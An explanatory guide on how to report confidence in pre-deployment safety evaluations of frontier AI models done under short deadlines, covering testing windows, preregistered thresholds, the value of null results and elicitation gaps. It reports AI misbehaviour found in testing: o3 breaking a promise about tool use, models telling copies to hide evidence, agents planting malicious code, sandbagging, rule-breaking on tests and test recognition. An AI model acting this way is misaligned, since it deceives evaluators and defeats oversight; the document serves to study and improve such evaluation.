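# How to report confidence in AI safety evaluations done under short deadlines

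## What pre-deployment evaluations are and how long evaluators get

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. These evaluations cover the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The dangers include helping to make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer networks, and carrying out AI research or other long projects without a person in control. Developers run these tests themselves, and many also bring in external evaluators, who use their own methods. The developer uses the results when deciding whether to release the model and with what safeguards, then reports them in a system card published with the model.

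External evaluators often have only days or a few weeks for this work. Anyone who relies on the results needs to know that, because finding no danger in six days is weaker evidence than finding none in two months.

### Who tests, and for what

Governments run two of the main external evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are nonprofits or private firms, most of which specialise. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how well models complete long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio for dangerous biological knowledge and Pattern Labs for hacking skill. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, listed nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5. It found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's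 Qwen3-Max.

Even a long list of testers can leave gaps, since each one covers only its own subject. METR said in its report on GPT-5 that it had not assessed alignment (whether the model's aims match what its developers intend), misuse, chemical and biological risks, or the model's ability to persuade. A reassuring finding from METR was therefore not evidence about any of these areas.

Evaluators also distinguish between capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. Apollo tested o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, for both, and OpenAI described the tests in the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. In one test, Apollo instructed o3 to sabotage another AI model. Because Apollo supplied the goal, the result showed only how good o3 was at sabotage. In another, Apollo told o3 that it would gain administrator rights only if it promised not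 to use a certain tool. o3 promised, then used the tool anyway. This is evidence of propensity, but it is limited because in this family of tests Apollo gives the model a goal and strongly nudges it to pursue that goal, which ordinary users may never do.

Good results on propensity are hard to interpret. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, METR (2026) warned that it might grow more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which a model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Ruling out such evasion requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, and METR considers it impossible within a traditional pre-deployment evaluation.

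Capability results have a different weakness. They depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the best it can do, which takes time, so a short window tends to produce a low estimate. An evaluator may rewrite the prompts, give the model better tools, allow it more computing time or train it further on the task. Signatories to the European Commission's (2025) Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, commit to elicitation at least as skilled as that of the people likely to misuse the model.

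### From test result to release decision

Most leading developers have a written safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. One example is the point where a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a two-stage process in which the developer's own staff first assess what the model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. External evaluators can contribute to both stages, but the company makes the decision.

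OpenAI followed this sequence with o3. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviewed the company's test results and determined that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the "High" threshold in biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs tested the models separately, and OpenAI summarised their findings in the system card. METR did not think its results pointed to significant catastrophic risk, but added that outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests on a fully trained model.

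Evaluators often test a slightly different version of a model from the one released to the public. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, although OpenAI gave its outside assessors, as a group, both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A finding about a checkpoint applies to the released model only to the extent that the two are similar, and an outside evaluator may have little way to check that.

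### The record of testing windows

No public register records how long evaluators get. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects the figures in the table from system cards and evaluators' own reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the search and spot-checked the results, so the list can guide readers to the original documents but can't replace them.

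| Model and release date | Evaluator | Stated window | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 3 to 9 September; METR had the smaller o1-mini for 12 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work fell within a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR's report) | Earlier checkpoints |
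| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | Access began seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November, preliminary findings on 14 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Testing began on 13 November; CAISI had one week |
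| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | CAISI had one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 2 to 9 April; two pre-release checkpoints |

Some of these numbers count the days an evaluator had access, some count the days it spent testing, and others count the days between first access and release. The choice changes the figure for GPT-5. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, a span of 17 weekdays. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Counting to the day before release gives 20 weekdays, but the last three came after METR had shared its preliminary results, and miclchen could not establish whether METR had access until the end.

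The two figures for o3 may reflect a similar difference. Fifteen working days are three weeks, so OpenAI's figure would match METR's if OpenAI was counting working days. The system card does not specify whether it means working days or calendar days.

Evaluators can't spend all of their access time testing, because they also have to connect their software to the model, fix what breaks, read the transcripts and write up the findings. CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, including a weekend. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, had less time than that for testing, and declined to give a formal assessment.

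The table may also be a poor guide to normal practice because it includes only cases in which someone disclosed a figure, and nearly all of those involve OpenAI or Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, relying largely on companies' own survey answers, found more variation. The longest continuous access that OpenAI had given any external evaluator before release was between two and three weeks, compared with three to five weeks for Google DeepMind and more than five for xAI. These are maximums, whereas the table mostly records single engagements, and outsiders cannot check xAI's answer because it did not name its evaluators. Still, the figures are reason enough not to treat one week as the industry standard.

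### The norm of 20 business days

People now measure these windows against a figure in the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice. In Appendix 3.4, signatories commit to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most of the risks and testing methods it covers.

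That number is an example of adequate time, so a shorter window is not automatically a breach. It covers the whole evaluation, from design to analysis, not only the days when the model is available. It applies to the developer's own testers and to external evaluators, whom Appendix 3.5 entitles to adequate time on the same terms. A developer may go without external evaluators if its model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

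The Code's legal reach is narrow too. Developers can follow it or show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had released every model in the table. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

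AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. It contains the same number with different qualifications. As quoted by miclchen, it describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems". A minor update to a familiar model would not need the full period.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, read the Code more strictly, treating 20 business days as the minimum that signatories must give external evaluators. The Code's sentence begins with "for example", which does not easily support so firm a reading, and they concede that the Code is open to interpretation. Their paper sorts evaluator access by how deeply evaluators can inspect the model, how much the developer tells them about it, and how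 long they have. The time scale runs from no access before release, through less than a week and windows of one to three weeks, to more than 20 business days.

They then combine the three dimensions into levels. At the lowest level, evaluators have little background information and can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, but they still get at least 20 business days. Most of the windows in the table would fall short of that. Charnock and colleagues also concluded from public documents that no leading company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's survey answer of more than five weeks, if accurate, would be an exception.

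### Two disputes over access

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing times. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with o3. Some had less than a week. One tester called the change "reckless", a remark repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve training a model further on dangerous material, only on older and weaker models. A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the final version.

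OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard required further training as part of a test.

The contrast between six months and a few days is probably too stark. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but the passage of its system card that miclchen quotes doesn't say how long any one person had access. METR had 15 days with o3, so "days" was true of some testers but not others. The later figures don't show a steady decline either, since METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. The Financial Times did establish that people inside the process thought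 their time and resources were inadequate, and dates alone can't refute that.

The second dispute was over Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI before the release, though comparable US organisations had access. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason at the time. British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American AI companies.

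The timing of Anthropic's decision to keep its latest model from UK pre-release testing invited speculation. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests, 17 of them by the previous model, Mythos 5. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the provider's cyber safeguards, and investigators found no real-world harm. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations as part of its response. Ticong also notes that AISI was able to test Mythos 5 while that model was restricted to selected US organisations, so such a restriction does not by itself explain the change.

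A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. TNW observed that withholding one model may be a single decision rather than a policy. Even so, the episode showed that AISI is in a weak position because it depends on companies to volunteer their models. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that governments should therefore make independent testing mandatory. An evaluator that receives a model after launch can still find problems, but, as Ticong observes, the developer can no longer change the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

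### Why windows are short, and what longer ones would buy

Competition is the most obvious cause of short deadlines, because rivals can gain ground while a company waits for an evaluator. Sources told the Financial Times in 2025 that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Google, Meta and xAI.

Giving evaluators access also creates security risks. Serious testing may require a version of the model without its usual refusals, which a dishonest evaluator could misuse. Some technical access can also reveal trade secrets. For example, a skilled outsider can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues tie these risks mainly to the depth of access, but a longer window prolongs the exposure. They think developers can manage most of the risk with measures already common in other industries, such as confidentiality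 agreements and accounts that expire automatically.

For those measures, staff have to set up the access, answer the evaluators' questions and oversee their work, and their time is scarce in the weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a dedicated liaison and follow shared standards, so they don't have to negotiate new terms for every model.

The last obstacle is that developers can keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release. Evaluators who start early have more time but risk testing a version that differs from the one released. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their own position, since a model may change significantly over 20 business days.

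They argue for longer windows because evaluators with three weeks or less can only try basic prompts, run existing tests and catch obvious problems. Evaluators usually don't have time to design new tests, build software suited to the particular model or repeat runs that failed. This makes false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability, more likely. More time also helps prevent false positives, because evaluators can check whether an alarming result holds up. The argument assumes that the number of staff stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work. A large team could do in one week what a small one does in three, although some steps, such as waiting for a long test to finish, do not go faster with more people.

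Developers can make up for part of a short window by sharing more with evaluators. Charnock and colleagues mention fuller information about the model, which lets evaluators make sense of their results sooner, and access to the model's word probabilities, which gives more precise estimates from fewer runs. But they warn that evaluators with very little time may be unable to use the extra material.

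A more drastic remedy is a fixed minimum waiting period before any release. If it bound every leading developer, none would lose ground to a competitor by waiting. But it is hard to decide when the period should start. If it starts with an early checkpoint, the developer can keep changing the model during the wait. If every change restarts it, a small correction could delay a release by weeks, and developers might hesitate to fix problems found late.

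Waiting also has drawbacks for the public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that in June 2026, at the US government's request, the company initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but argued that such a process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks against attack.

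People who are more worried about AI raise a different objection. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release unless development and internal use wait as well. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that before release, people inside the company may misuse the model, the model may behave harmfully during internal work, and thieves may steal it. Delaying only public release leaves these risks in place. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, but wants developers to start testing for dangerous abilities earlier. This would also ease the time shortage at the end, because evaluators could adapt their tests to an earlier checkpoint, then use a final week to rerun them on the version meant for release.

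## Deciding before testing what the results will be able to show

An evaluator who will have only a week with a model can do much of the thinking beforehand, starting by writing down the claim that the tests should support or refute. "The model is safe" is too broad to test, so the claim should name the threat, the checkpoint, the capability threshold, and the scores that would rule the capability in or out.

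Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test with thresholds set in advance. The model attempts long tasks involved in acquiring, designing and synthesising a virus. A score below 50% rules out the ability that calls for Anthropic's third level of safeguards, a score above 80% rules it in, and anything between means more testing is needed. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza task and 90% on a second task about a SARS coronavirus. Because the thresholds already existed, nobody had to decide after seeing the results whether 79% was reassuring.

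Evaluators need to define the threat narrowly. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area doesn't show that the model would score low in others. Similarly, in biology, *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) notes that a model that spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols may still be unable to help someone rescue a failed experiment. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, therefore asks outside testers to define, before they run any tests, what they are measuring and what they are leaving out.

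The claim must also match the version of the model that was tested. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6, some without safety training, and counted the highest score any of them reached. This is a cautious way to judge what the model could do, but some of the scores don't describe the version customers received.

### Why the rules come before the results

AISI writes and approves its experiments and a draft of its report before it starts work on the model. The draft covers the methods, the scoring rules, the points of comparison and the kind of headline statements to expect. Only details that depend on the model, such as the final prompts, stay open. AISI compares this to preregistration, in which scientists record a study's plan before collecting data. Planning ahead saves time in the testing window and lets reviewers check the plan while it can still be fixed. *STREAM (ChemBio)*,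 a reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), asks developers to state whether they preregistered the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong.

Preregistration also makes it harder to change a threshold once the score is known. In another Opus 4.6 test, experts used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier planned to treat an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. The experts averaged 6.6 errors, too many to trigger the warning under either threshold. But an average of three would have triggered it only under the old threshold, and readers would have needed to know when Anthropic made the change.

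It was harder to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic. The model had exceeded most of the score limits meant to rule this out, in one case scoring 0.61 against a limit of 0.60. Anthropic turned to a survey of 16 staff, but had set no cutoff for the result. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to become such a replacement within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Some of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. After contacting all five, Anthropic concluded that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 out of 16.

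The clarifications may all have been correct, but Anthropic describes no similar conversations with the eleven who gave the reassuring answer, and some of them might have changed their minds too. A rule written beforehand could have required following up with everyone or with nobody. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR doubted that so small a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR also noted that there were too few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume the model has it or admit to needing better tests.

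Anthropic's defence was reasonable: the old tests had become so easy that it could no longer learn much from them. An evaluator who discovers that a threshold is wrong shouldn't have to keep using it. The honest course is to report the old threshold beside the new one, with the result under each and the date and reason for the change.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

One valid success shows that a model has an ability. If the model breaks into a realistic test network without cheating, later failures don't show that it is incapable of doing so. The evaluator still has to check that the success is valid. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules in two parts of a programming test, and a high score earned that way doesn't show the intended skill. Reading the transcripts of apparent successes is therefore a good use of scarce time.

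A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the evaluator's elicitation fell short, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. Behavioural tests alone can therefore show the least a model can do, but they can't set an upper limit unless the evaluator assumes that the model is cooperating.

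This problem affected a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a model couldn't scheme (pursue hidden aims against its developers). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the argument took the model's failures at face value without giving any reason to rule out sandbagging. The tests also overlapped. The model failed all 11 tests of situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances), but nine of them came down to whether it noticed that it had to change a configuration file, so those nine failures provided little more evidence than one.

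*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful ability. That is fair if ruling out an ability means being certain it is absent. A null result can still lower an evaluator's suspicion, by an amount that depends mostly on how likely the test was to find the ability if it was there.

### What finding nothing is worth

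Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and let d be the probability that the test detects it if the model has it. Assume for now that the test never gives a false positive.

There are two ways to find nothing. The model may have the ability and the test may miss it, which has probability p(1 − d). Or the model may lack the ability, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that the model is capable after all is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

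P(capable | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are capable, so p is 20%. A test that catches half of the capable models (d = 50%) misses 100 of them and finds nothing in the 800 incapable ones. Of the 900 clean results, 100 are wrong, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is capable only from 20% to about 11%. With d = 90%, the test misses 20 capable models, so 20 of 820 clean results are wrong and the probability falls to about 2.4%.

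| Probability before testing | After finding nothing, d = 20% | d = 50% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

The acceptable probability that a model is unsafe depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of an unnecessary delay. If the first is 100 times greater, the odds that the model is unsafe should be no worse than 1 to 100 before release. If the initial probability is 20%, a single null result can lower the odds that far only if d is at least 96%. An evaluator can calculate this before testing starts, and may find that no test it could run in a week would be enough.

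Kaur points out that a test that flags nearly every model, safe or unsafe, can have a high detection rate and still be uninformative. Suppose a test flags 90% of capable models but also 85% of incapable ones. If evaluators initially put the probability that a model is capable at 20%, a negative result lowers it only to about 14%. Evaluators therefore need to know how often their test flags harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

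Repeating a test helps less than it seems to, because the attempts are rarely independent. Two independent attempts, each with d = 50%, would together catch 75% of capable models. But if a missing tool caused the first failure, it will also cause the second. Kaur counts a hundred prompts by one expert, each building on the last, as a single trial. An independent repeat uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from earlier attempts.

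### Where a detection rate could come from

The best way to estimate d is to plant cases and see how many the evaluator finds. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early exercise in which the company gave a model a hidden aim and asked teams of researchers who didn't know the aim to investigate.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Anthropic's own release checks in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, added two harmless ones, and gave all five to an auditor who didn't know which was which. The auditor worked with an automated agent and identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but left that evidence out when it summarised thousands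 of conversations.

Three out of three is a good result, but it is compatible with a wide range of values for d. A method that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch three in a row one time in eight. These saboteurs were also not trained to hide, so the result is only weak evidence about models that are. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 56 models with planted behaviours, and success at detecting them varied greatly with the method used to plant them. The value of d may therefore differ for each kind of hidden behaviour.

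In tests for an ability, a model already known to have it serves as the planted case. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability in them. Even if published, that detection rate would be too high for a new model that recognises the test and changes its behaviour.

Past misses are another source of information about d. METR pointed to mild misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and inferred that similar behaviour might remain undiscovered. Such misses prove that d is below 100%, but they can't show how far below, because nobody knows how many other cases remain hidden.

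The starting probability p is usually a judgement too, so evaluators should give a range for both p and d and show how the answer changes. Reporting "between 2% and 11%, depending on whether our tests would catch 90% or 50% of capable models" is more honest than reporting 2.4%. If evaluators have no basis for estimating d, they should report only that they found nothing.

### What to cut when time runs short

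With a few days, an evaluator can test one threat thoroughly or several lightly. If each of four threats has a 20% chance of being real, testing all four lightly, with a 30% chance of detecting each real threat (d = 30%), would find 0.24 dangerous abilities on average. Testing one thoroughly, with d = 90%, would find 0.18. If the tests find nothing, the light tests lower the probability of each threat to about 15%, while the thorough test lowers one to 2.4% and leaves the other three at 20%. Light testing is therefore better for finding dangerous abilities in a model nobody knows much about, and thorough testing is better when the release decision depends on ruling out one particular danger.

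AISI's plan combines quick and thorough tests. It starts with a few days of automated tests for signs of trouble across many areas. If these find any, AISI moves to one or two weeks of manual work, then several weeks of expert attacks and trials with human participants. The plan's weakness is that if the automated tests wrongly find nothing, the thorough ones never start. AISI considers it an open question how often this happens.

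Old tests are usually the right choice when time is short, because they already work and earlier models have scores on them. But they become too easy as models improve. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, and Anthropic concluded that its current hacking tests could no longer track progress. A low score on an old test can still be informative, but a near-perfect score only shows that the evaluator needs a harder test.

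Building a new test during the evaluation window is risky. Anthropic reported that, under time pressure, its staff used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was testing it. Anthropic didn't think this had caused a significant problem, but warned that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own results. It is better to build new tests between releases and try them on an older model, so that the window can be spent running them.

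### When a comparison with an earlier model is enough

Evaluators can save time by checking whether the new model is more capable than one already on the market. If it isn't, and the earlier model has caused no serious harm, releasing the new one should add little danger. For this argument to hold, there must be good evidence that the earlier model was safe enough, and the two models must have similar safeguards and be usable in similar ways. Evaluators must also have given both models the same tests, with equal effort to get the best performance from each, and the earlier model's scores must have left room for improvement.

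Groups being compared can easily end up tested under different conditions. In Anthropic's virus protocol trial, experts using Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 0.61. The newer model looks slightly less useful, but its group had three days and the earlier group had four, which Anthropic acknowledged might explain some of the difference.

Anthropic's separate trial of creative biology also produced a null result, with no statistically significant difference between people using the two models. The trial of the new model had only 20 participants, including those who had no AI help, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It would be accurate to report that the trial found no improvement, but claiming that the new model is no more capable would require a trial large enough to detect an improvement that mattered.

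Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a large change. On one set of biology questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.49, Opus 4.5 scored 0.52 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.60. Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which small steps carry models past a threshold without any one step looking alarming, and did not treat these scores as a strong reason to rule out danger. The remedy is to compare each new model with a fixed threshold, or at least with the last model that had a full assessment.

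Comparisons with an earlier model are weakest for propensity, because two models with similar abilities can have different aims. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 closely enough to make dangerous hidden goals very unlikely. METR, which had seen private information about the training, thought the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance.

### When the evaluator declines to conclude

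Sometimes evaluators should draw no conclusion from their tests. Apollo Research received early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for the system card, its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it thought it was being tested. Apollo believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It gave no formal assessment, and the summary states that Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

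The formula shows why this was reasonable. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, d may be close to zero, and finding nothing barely changes the probability.

The best argument for a partial statement is that AISI made one about the same model after three working days. It found no sabotage of safety research in its tests, then listed the reasons this might be wrong. The model might sabotage research very rarely, wait until it was confident of not being caught, or behave differently because it recognised the test. AISI had also tried only a limited number of scenarios. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses similarly limited wording for earlier models, calling its results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. UK AISI later reported no spontaneous sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7, but added that this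 was not enough to conclude that the models would never undermine safety work. Readers learn more from statements like these than from silence, and Treutlein and colleagues showed that even a short audit can catch a model that makes no effort to hide.

The case against reporting a partial finding is that caveats tend to get lost. "Apollo found no egregious misalignment" would make a good headline, but few people would repeat the caveat that the model suspected it was being tested. A developer could then give a respected evaluator too little time and still get a reassuring statement from it. Apollo also had less basis for a partial finding than AISI, since it had judged that it couldn't learn much from its existing tests.

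Declining to give a result is also risky, because everyone may carry on as if nothing had happened. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on the system card, argues that Apollo's failure to reach a result should have caused alarm and that Anthropic treated it as a minor detail. The criticism is partly fair. Anthropic published the summary in full and had other evidence, including AISI's tests and its own, but it should still count a missing assessment as a gap when deciding whether to release the model.

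Apollo was right to withhold a verdict, but it could have published more of what it saw. Reporting the number of scenarios, the share in which the model mentioned being tested, and the time needed for better experiments would have helped readers without implying that the model was safe. Evaluators can agree with the developer beforehand on what would lead them to withhold a verdict, such as the model suspecting a test in a set share of scenarios, or a failure to detect a planted case. If they do withhold one, the developer should have to name the other evidence it is relying on, or wait.

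## Estimating how much ability the test failed to bring out

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do after longer or more skilled work. It matters because someone who wants to misuse the model may have months to improve on the evaluator's methods.

An evaluator can't measure all the ability a test missed, because that would require the work there was no time to do. *Declare and Justify* (2024) treats adequate elicitation as an assumption that developers should have to state and defend. It argues that regulation should require developers to halt development when they can't defend the assumption, but concedes that many such assumptions can't currently be justified well. Applied strictly, that rule could stop almost any project. A more workable rule is for evaluators to list what may have held the model back, measure what they can, and add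 a margin for the rest.

### Where the gap comes from

The times below are rough estimates for a team whose test software already works.

| Source | Usual effect on the score | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Too low, or too high if the evaluator tuned them on the scored tasks | Hours to two days |
| Scaffold | Too low | A day to adapt an existing one, weeks to build one |
| Tools | Too low if a useful tool is missing, too high if a browser lets the model look up answers | Hours to days |
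| Token budget | Too low | Little staff time, but long runs can take days |
| Number of attempts | Too low if real users can retry more often, too high if they can't | Hours to days of extra runs |
| Refusals | Too low | Hours if the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse, otherwise days or more |
| Fine-tuning | Too low | Weeks, usually with the developer's help |
| Infrastructure faults | Usually too low, though grading errors can go either way | Hours to fix a known fault, days to find hidden ones |
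| Early checkpoint | Usually too low, because training continues | Days to rerun the tests, once the final version arrives |

Some problems with prompts are easy to spot. OpenAI reported that o4-mini struggled with a set of software management tasks because it didn't submit its answers in the required format. This failure is weak evidence about whether the model can manage software projects, and clearer instructions might fix it within an hour.

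A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. A poor choice of scaffold can lower the model's score. METR (2024) found that the same GPT-4 model did noticeably worse in two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and LangChain ReAct, than in METR's own basic one. The effect may be smaller for recent models. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a set of command-line tasks, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 83.8% with Anthropic's scaffold and 80.5% with one from the benchmark's team. Each score has a margin of error of 2.3 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

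Extra tools can raise or lower a score. Web browsing raised o3's result by 7% on a set of unpublished OpenAI questions about practical biological knowledge. On tests built from public material, browsing may let the model look up the answers, so OpenAI excluded browsing from several results.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if o3 succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and by that measure o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 12 about 72% of the time. The 72% figure is relevant for a criminal who can retry unnoticed, but it overstates the danger from one whose first failure would raise an alarm. Apollo made too few attempts in some of its sabotage tests of o3. It planned up to five per test, but managed only one in some cases and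 got no results in others.

Refusals can hide an ability completely. In OpenAI's test of knowledge about biological weapons, the versions of o3 and o4-mini intended for release refused every question on operational planning, while versions without refusals scored above 20% in every category. Evaluators who have only the public product face this problem throughout their testing, and Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits may prevent them from collecting enough runs.

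Outside evaluators can do least about the ability they miss by not fine-tuning a model, that is, training it further on the task. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and thought full access to the model might give much stronger results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that further training brought out abilities in models built to hide them behind a password, but warns that this may be easier than with models that underperform deliberately without having been built to.

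An early checkpoint differs from the other sources of underestimation because even a skilled evaluator cannot measure what later training will add. The evaluator can only ask for time to rerun a few tests on the final version.

### The first attempts to measure it

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training. The published results used many different tests, so the researchers converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score using a technique, and would need a larger amount C′ to reach the same score without it, the gain is C′/C.

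Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests and needed no training, though each answer cost about ten times as much to produce. Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools had a gain above 20 on some tests, for about 0.1% of the cost of the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers, had little confidence in any single estimate, and noted that many gains applied only to narrow kinds of task. But because the techniques cost so little, many people could use them to improve a model after its release. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", under which safeguards start at a level of ability below the one thought to be dangerous.

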